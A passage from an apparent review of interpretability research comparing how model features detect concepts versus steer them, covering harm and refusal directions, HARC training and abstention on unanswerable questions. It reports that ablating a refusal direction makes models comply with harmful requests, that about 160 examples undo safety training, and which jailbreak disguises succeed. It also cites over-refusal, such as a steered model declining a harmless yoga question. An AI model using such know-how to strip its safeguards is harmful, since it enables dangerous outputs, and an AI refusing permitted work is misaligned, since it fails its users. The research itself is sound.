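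For example, a feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", with an occasional "primary school". The "hair" feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair, but at a higher strength the model only repeated "hair".

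The "primary" feature did affect the output, though. The model continued as if the previous word had been "primary", which is often followed by "school". Even at medium strength it wrote about a teacher, which Arad and colleagues count as no effect. The output score misses such effects because it counts only tokens on the feature's own list. Some of the rare features with high scores on both measures behave similarly. Strengthening a feature for "contact" made the model write "lenses", which happened to be further down the list. A feature with a low output score therefore does not promote the tokens its decoder vector points to, but it may still have other effects.

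Both scores also concern individual tokens, so a feature that responded to deception in many different wordings could be an excellent detector and still have an input score of zero. This may partly explain why middle-layer features score low on both.

### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Arad and colleagues were responding to AxBench, a benchmark that tests many methods on both detecting and steering the same 500 concepts. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took the concepts from automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope features and had a language model write texts with and without each one. They tested every method at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B. For steering, a language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, one each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so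 a response rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

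The probe and the mean difference detected concepts equally well, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high on steering. This extends the finding for truthfulness to many concepts. When Wu and colleagues used labeled texts to pick the autoencoder feature that best detected a concept, detection improved greatly, but steering got slightly worse (last two rows).

ReFT-r1, a method that Wu and colleagues introduced, shows that the same vector can be good at both detecting a concept and producing it. During training, the method adds the vector to the hidden states in proportion to how strongly the vector detects the concept in the text, and adjusts the vector to make texts containing the concept more likely. The resulting vectors detected concepts about as well as the probes and steered the model more than five times as well. Training a vector only to detect a concept does not make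 it good at producing that concept.

Other ways of ranking features by their activations have the same weakness. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) used the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", after which Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the top-ranked feature barely changed this probability, while zeroing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, but they also prove that two models could behave identically on every ordinary text and still respond in opposite ways to a push in a direction along which the activations from those texts never vary. Without further assumptions about the model, no statistic computed from ordinary texts can determine the effect of such a push.

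An autoencoder often splits one concept into several similar features, some less active than others, so a ranking can also miss features that steer well. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) added lower-ranked features whose decoder vectors resembled those of high-ranked ones. This raised the steering success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and ranking method they tested, though usually by less than three percentage points.

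### How much the output score helps

Arad and colleagues tested their output score on AxBench by dropping every feature that scored below a threshold. These are the steering scores for Gemma-2-9B:

| Features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
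| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They report that filtering features improved steering two- to threefold, which brought autoencoders close to supervised methods. That figure compares their filtered features with the scores Wu and colleagues published. When they repeated the test without dropping any features, their scores were already much higher than the published ones, possibly because they used different instructions or because the judge's ratings were unstable. Compared with that repeat, the strictest threshold improved steering by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. Each feature in the test belongs to one concept, so dropping a feature also drops its concept, and the higher averages cover fewer and perhaps easier concepts.

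The gain may not carry over to other layers. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a test at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B in which a language model selected features using descriptions of both what activated them and what they changed. Over a range of thresholds, this selection did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no selection, which implies that the output score did slightly worse than no selection.

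Jørgensen and Hansen found that what activates a feature can be a better guide than AxBench suggested. They matched features to the tags users had put on Stack Exchange posts, looking for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest. They also dropped features with low output scores and tuned the steering strength for each feature. Steering then came close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored 0.615 in AxBench, but remained behind prompting. They also report that steering toward a feature's label worked surprisingly well when they selected features only by what activated them. Some of the apparent gap between detectors and producers in AxBench may therefore come from poor feature descriptions.

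### Reading and writing with single dimensions

In *The Signs Were Always There*, Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026) report the stronger finding that the hidden-state dimensions used for reading a concept have almost no overlap with those used for writing it. They train nothing, and they treat each dimension separately, looking only at whether its value is positive or negative.

To find the reading dimensions for animals, they choose 50 animal words and run every token in the vocabulary through the model by itself. For each dimension, let p be the share of animal words that make it positive and q the share of other tokens that do. The dimension's score is

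(1 + |p − q|)/2

and it joins the reading set if the score is at least 0.75. A dimension that is positive for 90% of animal words and 30% of other tokens scores 0.8 and qualifies. To detect animals, they count how many dimensions in the set have the expected sign. Across concepts, this gave an average AUROC of at least 0.998 on single words and 0.82 to 0.96 in running text.

The writing pattern is the sign, plus or minus, of each entry in the sum of the animal words' unembedding vectors.

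The main evidence that reading and writing use nearly disjoint dimensions is a rank correlation of 0.01 to 0.11 between how well a dimension reads the concept and its sign in the writing pattern. A correlation near zero suggests that reading and writing are unrelated, in which case their dimensions would still overlap by chance. The measure is also odd, because how well a dimension reads the concept has no sign, so it may not correlate with a sign even if reading and writing use the same dimensions. A second measurement is more informative. Taken one at a time, the dimensions that matter most for writing detected the concept with an average AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.61.

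Some of this separation probably comes from differences between layers. In three of the four language models, the reading set came from a layer three quarters of the way through, while the unembedding applies to the last layer. In an image classifier, the correlation rose from 0.02 in the earlier layers to 0.44 at the last layer, where the classifier computes its output directly from the hidden state.

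The reading dimensions also affect the output. Flipping their signs lowered the scores of the concept's tokens by 5 to 24 points for most concepts, while flipping random dimensions usually had a much smaller effect. Forcing the reading dimensions to the expected signs had little effect, but according to Nalagatla and colleagues they already had those signs, so this test doesn't show whether they could introduce a concept where it is absent.

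When the researchers pushed the outputs of the attention layers toward the writing pattern, the models brought up the concept in fluent text in 60–77% of trials. With the pattern for food, for example, Gemma continued "Yesterday I went to the" with a trip to a supermarket.

### Which layers steer best

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared detection and steering layer by layer in three models that accept text, sound and images. To measure detection, they tested how well probes trained on emotions in sound or images recognized the same emotions in text. To measure steering, they shifted the model's activations along a mean difference between emotional and neutral examples, after removing the two directions in which the examples varied most. They then used a separate classifier to label the emotion of the text the model wrote.

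| Model | Number of layers | Best layer for the probe | Best layer for steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 28 | 27 | 20 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 | 15 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 | 19 |

The layers are numbered from zero, so layer 27, where the probe for Qwen was best, is the last layer. Steering toward joy there had no more effect than steering in a random direction. Steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.55, about 26 times the effect at layer 27, but this compares four layers with one. Steering at layer 18 alone raised it by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27. Both ratios are imprecise because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero.

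Wang and colleagues report that in Qwen, steering is most effective at layer 19, the probe reaches 95% of its best accuracy at layer 20, and the word for the emotion enters the top 50 tokens of the logit lens at layer 23. They suggest that steering works best when the model has represented the emotion but has not yet settled on a word.

The best layers for steering and for the probe are only one layer apart, a gap too small to support this order. The best layer for steering varied from 17 to 20 depending on the emotion, and from 18 to 20 depending on the steering strength. The difference in later layers is much clearer, with the probe staying accurate up to the last layer while steering gradually loses all effect. Sadeghi and Becker found the same for truthfulness in LLaMA.

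MiniCPM is weak evidence on whether the best layer for probing comes before or after the best layer for steering. Its probe worked best at an earlier layer than steering did, the reverse of the other two models. But steering it toward joy at four layers at once had no clear effect, so its best steering layer may mean little.

### Why output features appear late but steering peaks earlier

Arad and colleagues found features with high output scores mostly in the last third of the model. Wang and colleagues found that steering worked best between 48% and 74% of the way through and failed in the last layers. The two studies measured different effects, so their results need not conflict.

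The output score measures whether a push makes the model's next token one of those the decoder vector points to. Near the end of the model, few computations remain that could change the vector, so one that points to "hair" will promote "hair". Wang and colleagues instead judged the emotion of up to 80 tokens of text. To turn a push toward joy into a cheerful story, the model needs some of its later layers to choose different events and words. On a smaller scale, the later layers turned the "primary" feature's push toward one word into a prediction of another.

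AxBench offers a partial check, since its judge rated whole responses. Wu and colleagues found that both autoencoder features and mean differences steered better at the earlier of the two layers they tested in each model. In Gemma-2-9B, for example, the mean difference scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. But when Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment, layer 31 did better than layer 20 at every threshold except the strictest.

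Nalagatla and colleagues saw both patterns in the same models. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, the concept was equally easy to detect at layers 48 and 60, but flipping the reading signs changed the scores of the concept's tokens at layer 60 and not at layer 48. They suggest that the layers after 48 restore the flipped signs from earlier context. But to bring a concept into fluent text, they had to stop pushing 62% to 88% of the way through the layers, depending on the model. Pushing closer to the output made the concept appear more often but also made the text repetitive, as with the repeated "hair".

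This supports the view that late layers are better for promoting a particular word and somewhat earlier ones are better for changing what the text is about. The evidence is indirect because flipping signs and pushing attention outputs are different interventions. A direct test would be to apply the same vectors at every layer and measure both the rise in their own tokens and how much the whole text changes.

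## Harmfulness and refusal: judging a request and declining it

A feature for hair steers well if it makes the model write about hair, so the behavior matches the concept. But developers train chat models to decline harmful requests, so detecting harm should lead to a refusal rather than harmful text. Harm and refusal occur together so regularly that researchers at first thought one direction represented both.

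### The refusal direction

A chat program wraps each user message in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the message ends and the reply begins. The model processes these tokens after the whole request and just before the first word of its answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of refusals at these tokens in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

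They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed the difference between the two sets' mean activations at every layer and at every template token after the instruction. They kept the candidate direction that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing little else. They chose it for its effect on refusals, not for how well it detects harm.

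The models normally refused nearly all of a separate set of 100 harmful instructions. Ablating the direction at every layer and token position largely stopped these refusals, and adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". With the ablation built into its weights, Llama-2 7B complied with 79.9% of harmful requests without a system prompt but only 22.6% with its default one, which contains safety guidelines.

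This direction could represent either harm or refusal. People took it to represent harm because it is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and because the steered Gemma gave harm as its reason for refusing. But the models refused almost all of the harmful prompts and almost none of the harmless ones, so the direction is equally a mean difference between refused and accepted prompts. Telling harm from refusal requires harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses.

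### Two positions in the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected both kinds of exception. They compared hidden states at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template. At both positions, the model has read the whole request. They chose these positions because models often stopped refusing harmful prompts when they removed the template tokens after the instruction, which suggested that the refusal forms at those tokens.

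At each position, they computed the average state of the harmful requests that the model refused and of the harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to each exception, meaning a harmful request that the model accepted or a harmless one that it refused. At the last instruction token, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful request was closer to the average for refused harmful requests. At the last template token, they grouped by the model's behavior, and the same request was closer to the average for accepted harmless requests. The researchers also tested the other template tokens and several tokens before them, but only the last instruction token separated both kinds of exception by harmfulness in every model.

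Zhao and colleagues point out a weakness in the result for the template token. The state there might represent harm too, and the model might have misjudged the exceptions. If the model mistook a harmful request for a harmless one, it would accept the request, and the state would be grouped with those of harmless requests, so the grouping would look the same.

The hidden state at the last instruction token depends heavily on which token it is. If one set of prompts tends to end in a question mark and the other in a plain word, a direction can separate the sets without representing harm. The exceptions only partly guard against this, because if the harmful requests that a model accepts come from the same collections as those it refuses, they probably have similar endings.

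### Reply inversion

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction, the mean difference between harmful and harmless instructions at the last instruction token, and a refusal direction at the template token. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals could not show whether the two directions do different things.

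They needed a task in which recognizing harm and refusing would lead to opposite words. In their reply inversion task, they tell the model that a user wants to do something, such as make a cake, and ask whether this could cause harm. The model has to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise, so recognizing harm calls for an agreeable word rather than a refusal.

| Request | No steering | Steering with the harmfulness direction | Adding the refusal direction |
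|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

These answers are typical, but not every request followed the pattern. The result for the harmfulness direction is persuasive because the same vector makes the model refuse in ordinary use and answer "Certainly" in this task. A vector that only made refusal words more likely could not have both effects.

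Adding the refusal direction leaves the answer about the cake at "No" and changes the answer about the bomb to "No", so the direction apparently pushes the model toward "No" whatever the request is. Such a push could hide a change in the model's judgment of harm. The task therefore shows that the refusal direction works differently from the harmfulness direction, but it does not establish Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that the refusal direction mostly leaves that judgment alone.

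A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" to a question is not a refusal. The reader argued that a model that was really refusing would decline to answer, so the experiment might even undermine the claim that this direction controls refusal. The researchers replied that they named the direction for its effect, which is to make the model produce words that mean refusal in the given context. They accepted that this may be shallower than a true refusal. They expected that a model not instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No" would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still say something like "No".

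If the direction mainly promotes negative words, it could produce full refusals simply because a reply that opens with "I am unable to" tends to continue that way, as Gemma's answer about yoga did. It remains unclear whether models also represent a decision to decline, separate from the words.

The harmfulness result has also varied across other models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) steered models along a harm direction and counted how many replies flipped to the opposite judgment. In Qwen2.5-14B, 33% flipped. In Llama-3.1-8B, 23% flipped at first, but none did in a stricter repeat that matched the steering strength and compared the harm direction with random ones. The harm direction instead moved replies toward "safe". Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

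### Judgments of harm that outlast refusal

If a model still represents a request as harmful when it fails to refuse, a detector could use that representation to identify the harmful requests the model accepts. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether the model's hidden state for it falls in the harmful or the harmless cluster. They tested it on prompts that the models had failed to refuse. For prompts that used persuasion on Qwen2, they report that Latent Guard classified 75% correctly, against 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to recognize unsafe content. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused. Persuasion was one of its best cases, and they describe Latent Guard as competitive with Llama Guard 3 across all the types of prompt.

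Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models' behavior changed, but the internal harmfulness signal stayed largely the same, so Latent Guard kept working. This is good evidence that refusal can change without the judgment of harm changing.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found something similar in 12 small models from four families. A linear direction could separate harmful from harmless requests in base models (which have had no chat training), instruction-tuned models, and models with the refusal direction removed. Fitting the direction took only 100 labeled requests of each kind.

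Pretraining seems to supply much of the ability to recognize harm, while refusal comes mostly from later training. Reblitz-Richardson compared how the two develop in OLMo-3-7B, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. A set of directions for moral content was nearly complete by the end of pretraining, and fine-tuning then rotated it by about 40 degrees. In the base model, contrasting harmful with harmless requests gave a direction whose cosine similarity to the final refusal direction was only 0.155. That is about twice what a matched random comparison would give, so the base model contained at most a faint precursor of the refusal direction.

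In *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory report for which Bryan Maruyama and Daniele Pace did the core experiments, steering the chat model with harm directions from late pretraining had modest effects of the expected kind. Directions from any stage of later training worked much better. Later training may have strengthened the harm direction's connection to behavior. But it may also have rotated the direction, as it did the moral ones, in which case the older directions would have worked less well because they no longer quite matched the chat model's own.

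These findings suggest that a model may answer a harmful request either because it failed to represent the harm or because it represented the harm and did not act on it. Refusal rates do not show which of the two happened. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that the two cases need opposite remedies: more or better safety data in the first, and a repair to the way the model uses its judgment in the second.

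### HARC: training harm and refusal to rise together

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) attempted such a repair. They first compared the harm and refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They took the harm direction from the last instruction token and the refusal direction from a template token after it. The two were closest at layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Information about harm may reach the template token by the middle of the model and become specific to refusal later. Qwen2.5-7B does not fit this explanation, because the cosine between its two directions stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the layers and had no such peak.

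The researchers computed both directions from the same harmful and harmless prompts, so the two calculations differ only in token position. Their analysis of the model's replies separates harm and refusal better. They obtained harmful replies by ablating the refusal direction, then averaged the hidden states over the first 32 tokens of each reply. Subtracting the averages for harmless replies from those for harmful replies gave a harm direction. Subtracting the averages for harmful replies from those for refusals gave a refusal direction that compares refusing harmful requests with complying with them.

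Chua and colleagues applied these directions to three kinds of disguised request that had succeeded against Llama. Requests that gave the model a persona scored high on harm but low on refusal, innocuously reworded requests showed the reverse, and requests hidden in computer code scored low on both. The harm score rose again while the model was writing its reply, reaching the level of ordinary harmful replies for personas and rewording but rising less for code. The model therefore often represents its own output as harmful even when it did not represent the request as harmful. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers measured each group at the token where its scores peaked.

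The reworded requests scored high along the refusal direction, yet the model complied, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single direction controls refusal. Arditi and colleagues had selected such directions because adding or removing them changes whether the model refuses. A direction can pass that test and still fail to reliably predict whether the model will refuse.

HARC fine-tunes the model so that both scores rise on harmful prompts and neither does on harmless ones. Let p_harm be the cosine between the hidden state at the last instruction token and the harm direction, and p_ref the cosine between the state at the template token and the refusal direction. The loss is

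harmful prompt: max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref)

harmless prompt: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

Suppose a harmful prompt has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1. The harm term is zero and the refusal term is 0.4, so this loss only pushes the refusal score up. The researchers apply the same loss to the replies. They also train the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalize any change in its predictions on harmless ones.

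Although the method's full name is Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, neither score appears in the other's term, and both depend on the prompt's label. After training, the two directions were much better aligned in the trained layers. We would expect this if both had learned to follow the label, so it does not show that a rise in the harm score now causes a refusal. A more direct test would be to add the harm direction before and after training and compare how often the model refuses.

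However, the extra loss terms helped. In Llama-3.1-8B, training on refusals with the penalty alone reduced the average score of three attacks from 0.492 to 0.233, and adding the coupling terms reduced it to 0.120. Refusals of safe requests also fell, from 6.5% to 3.5%.

The main results cover four attacks. A language model rated how harmful each reply was, and the table shows the average on a scale from 0 to 1. XSTest and CoCoNot measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the capability score is an average over five benchmarks.

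| Model | Attack score | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% | 0.668 → 0.670 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% | 0.714 → 0.717 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% | 0.793 → 0.795 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% | 0.798 → 0.785 |

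In the two smaller models, HARC made attacks much less successful with almost no increase in over-refusal. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did worse on both measures in Llama-3.1-8B, with an attack score of 0.157 and refusals on 23.9% of the XSTest prompts. HARC made the larger models similarly more robust, but over-refusal also rose, by 12 percentage points on CoCoNot in Qwen2.5-72B. Chua and colleagues describe over-refusal at this scale as close to the baseline, which understates the increase.

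Requests hidden in code remained the hardest, and their score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama-3.1-8B. Chua and colleagues say this is because these requests are nearly perpendicular to both directions, which they say gives the loss almost no gradient. This cannot be right as stated, because the gradient of a cosine is largest when the two vectors are perpendicular. More likely, what the model learned from ordinary harmful prompts carries over only to disguised requests that it already represents as somewhat harmful. If so, HARC would improve how the model uses its judgment of harm but not its ability to detect harm.

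Someone with access to the weights could also easily undo the repair with about 160 harmful training examples, roughly as many as it takes to undo ordinary fine-tuning.

### One concept with two roles, or two concepts

The cosine between the harm and refusal directions depends heavily on how one measures it, so a low value is weaker evidence for two concepts than it appears. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson obtained cosines of 0.98, 0.49 and 0.16, depending on where and how he extracted the directions. For the highest value, he built both directions from overlapping sets of prompts, which nearly guaranteed that they would be similar.

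The choice of prompts can also make the cosine misleadingly low. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes an early analysis that found a cosine of about 0.1 and treated harm and refusal as separate features. The prompts included many harmless requests that the model refused because they contained alarming words. A new set of prompts varied harm and wording independently, with 120 prompts of each type. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request, with or without alarming words. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming words and 8% of those without them. Refusal in this model mostly depended on whether the request was harmful, and the low cosine had largely come from harmless requests refused for their wording.

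The difference in token position also matters, because if harm at the template token is an echo feature in Wattenberg and Viégas's sense, a single concept would have nearly perpendicular directions at the two positions.

The angle between two directions does not determine how they interact. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that changing one direction can alter the effect of another perpendicular to it. Different directions can also have similar effects. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals of requests beyond the model's abilities. Each kind has its own direction, but steering along any of them gives about the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.

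Interventions are more informative. Removing the refusal direction should damage the model's judgment of harm if harm and refusal are one concept with two roles, but not if they are separate concepts. Reblitz-Richardson ran a similar test using moral judgment instead of harm. In OLMo-3, ablating the refusal direction ended all refusals and changed moral judgment by only two percentage points. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the accuracy of moral judgment from 75% to 60%, while ablating random directions hardly changed it. This suggests that refusal and moral judgment are separable in OLMo-3 but partly entangled in Llama.

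A model's detection of harm influences whether it refuses. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), suppressing features for harm also suppressed features for refusal later in the model and made a refusal less likely. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers disabled the attention heads that produce refusals, then added a vector for harm at up to 20 times its normal strength, and the refusals did not come back. The harm vector apparently causes refusals only through those heads.

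The evidence favors separate representations of harm and refusal, with harm as one of the inputs to refusal. Harm's share of that input seems to differ between models. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as embezzling an employer's funds and managing them honestly, and copied parts of the hidden state from one request to the other. In OLMo-3, copying only the harm direction reproduced 33% of the effect that a full swap had on the refusal signal. Copying 16 directions for moral content did no better on refusal, at 24%, but reproduced 66% of the effect on moral judgment. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions reproduced 85% of the effect on refusal, and the harm direction alone reproduced 59%. With 42 pairs, the difference between refusal and judgment in OLMo-3 was not statistically clear. These figures describe internal signals, not actual refusals.

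With only one model per family, this difference between Llama and OLMo could be an accident of two training runs rather than a difference between the families. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared small models that shared their pretraining data and safety training but differed in the random seed of pretraining. Across prompts, the rates at which two such models failed to refuse had a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.98 for models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the order of their later training examples.

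A more decisive experiment would combine reply inversion with the missing controls. It would add and remove each direction, along with random directions of the same size, and measure both the refusals and the answers to the question about harm. The model would answer with arbitrary labels such as A and B, with their meanings swapped in half the trials, so that a push toward the word "No" would not be mistaken for a judgment about harm. The prompts used to extract the directions would have matching endings and equally alarming wording. If any intervention changed the refusals but not the answers, refusal would be more than a second role of the harm concept. If every intervention that changed one also changed the other in proportion, a single concept would be the simpler explanation.

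## Unanswerable questions: recognising that there is no answer and saying so

A chat model should also decline to answer some harmless questions, because it does not know the answer or because there is none. Researchers call this abstention, to distinguish it from refusing a harmful request. Language models often fail to abstain. For example, a model may confidently name a city when asked for the capital of Norlandia, a country that does not exist. As with harmful requests, the model may represent that something is wrong with the question but answer it anyway. Two studies from 2026 found such a representation. Steering with it had the opposite of the intended effect in one study and worked in the other.

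### Invented names

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two sets perfectly (AUROC of 1). Yet the model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things.

Before any layer had run, the length of a name's input vector already identified invented names like Norlandia with 83% accuracy, so part of the signal may simply be that the name is rare. Galeone and colleagues argue that the signal reflects more than rarity, because one attention head also separated obscure real things from well-known ones with an AUROC of 0.993. But obscure names are rare too, so this result does not rule out rarity as the explanation.

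The mean difference between the two sets also separated them perfectly. But when the researchers added it to the hidden state, the model refused less and fabricated more. They give no figures for this effect, and suggest that the vector mostly captured differences in how the prompts were built. They also amplified, by up to 50 times, a sparse autoencoder feature that responds to unknown names, and switched off the 500 neurons that best distinguished the two sets. Neither intervention changed how often the model refused.

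Directions built from words worked better. The researchers built a second detection direction by averaging the unembedding vectors of cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately", and subtracting the average for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". Steering with this direction reduced fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, with no false refusals on 50 real questions. They built a refusal direction the same way, subtracting the average for words such as "Yes" and "The" from the average for words such as "No" and "cannot".

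The paper's central number, a cosine of 0.12 between detection and refusal, was measured between these two word-based directions, not between the probe and the refusal direction. It also depends on the choice of words, since "I" and "The" play the same role in both lists while "It" plays opposite roles. The mean difference had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

In four models, the word-based cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20, and in Gemma it was almost identical before and after instruction training. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the gap between detecting and refusing begins in pretraining. But they computed both directions from the unembedding alone, so the match shows only that instruction training hardly changed the unembedding vectors of these words.

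The researchers rotated the word-based detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction to make it steer better, then tested the result on two new sets of 30 questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names, and from 13% to 60% for plausible inventions, such as the signatory of a "Treaty of Valmora". The model wrongly refused one of 55 questions about real things.

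These tests compared the rotated direction with no steering at all, so the rotation may account for little of the gain. The researchers had chosen the angle using 20 other invented names. The model refused 60% of those without steering, 85% with the unrotated direction and 90% with the 15-degree rotation. The last two figures differ by one question, and every angle tested, up to 90 degrees, gave between 80% and 90%.

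### A formatting habit that one vector detects and controls

Galeone and colleagues contrast fabrication with a formatting habit. When asked for data in JSON, Gemma wraps it in code-block marks unless the prompt tells it not to. The researchers subtracted the unembedding vector for these marks from the one for an opening brace. This direction separated wrapped replies from clean ones. Adding it in the last six layers also removed the marks from every reply in a test with arithmetic questions, while none of 100 random directions did.

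The researchers rejected the idea that a behavior is easier to steer when its detection and control directions have a higher cosine. Formatting has a cosine of 1 because they used the same vector for both directions. When they instead computed a formatting detector from hidden states, it was nearly perpendicular to the direction that removes the marks. By that measure, formatting looks no easier to steer than fabrication.

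The interpretation also assumes that each behavior has a single detection direction. For invented names, the mean-difference direction and the word-based direction both worked almost perfectly as detectors, but the cosine between them was only 0.11.

According to Galeone and colleagues, the two behaviors differ in whether the direction that steers the model also works as a detector. The formatting direction has an AUROC near 1, whereas the refusal direction detects invented names with an AUROC of only about 0.7. They compared only two behaviors, so they could not test whether this difference holds as a general rule.

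### Impossible math and code

In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) used questions that have no answer under the rules of mathematics or Python, such as dividing 84 by zero or adding a number to a word. They paired each with an answerable question of the same kind, making 800 pairs for math and 800 for code, and checked that the unanswerable questions could not be identified by their length.

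They computed a recognition direction as follows. First, they found the 100 directions along which the hidden states of answerable questions vary most, and removed them from every hidden state. They interpret this variation as mostly topic and wording. Then they took the difference between the mean remaining states for impossible and answerable questions. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, the resulting direction detected impossible questions before the model had written a word, with an average AUROC of 0.939. Without the first step, the average was 0.907.

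The recognition direction had an average cosine of 0.087 with the safety-refusal direction, which Du and Hu extracted from harmful and harmless prompts, as Arditi and colleagues had done. The value is this low partly because of the first step: with nothing removed from either direction, the average cosine was 0.24, and it reached 0.78 in one case. A low cosine is also unsurprising because a request to divide by zero is not harmful.

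They therefore computed a third direction from the models' behavior, by taking the average state for impossible questions that the model acknowledged were impossible and subtracting the average for those it answered anyway. This direction had a cosine of about 0.40 with the recognition direction and 0.08 with the safety-refusal direction.

Du and Hu steered four models by adding the recognition direction on answerable questions, to see whether the model would call them invalid, and subtracting it on impossible ones, to see whether the model would answer them. They measured the effect as the percentage of replies that changed in the expected way, minus the percentage that changed under a random push of the same size. At the best of four steering strengths, 10 of the 16 tests on math and code gave an effect of 33 to 52 percentage points. These included all four tests of Mistral-7B and both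 code tests of Qwen3-14B, but neither of Qwen3-14B's math tests.

None of these 16 tests covers the failure that prompted the study, where a model answers an impossible question instead of admitting that it has no answer, but a coarser experiment on 16 models did. Adding the direction at the best strength for each model reduced made-up answers by an average of 13 points for math and 9 for code. These figures do not subtract the effect of adding a random direction, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

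### Why steering backfired in one study and worked in the other

The cosines with refusal don't explain the disagreement, because they were equally low in both studies. The studies differ in several other ways, but no experiment has varied these one at a time.

Du and Hu's method removes most of the variation in topic and wording from the mean difference, whereas Galeone and colleagues' vector, also a mean difference, apparently consisted largely of that variation. But removing the variation can't be essential for producing abstention, because an ordinary mean difference can also produce it.

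In *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) computed one mean difference from questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, one from unsolvable math problems and one from questions with a false premise. The three vectors had cosines of only 0.24 to 0.57 with one another, so the researchers extracted their main shared component, which was almost identical to their average. They then used it to steer the same three models that Sadeghi and Becker had used. The models abstained on 78–100% of answerable questions that they had previously answered, compared with at most 13% when steered in a random direction. On a trivia dataset that was not used to compute the direction, they abstained on 88–93%.

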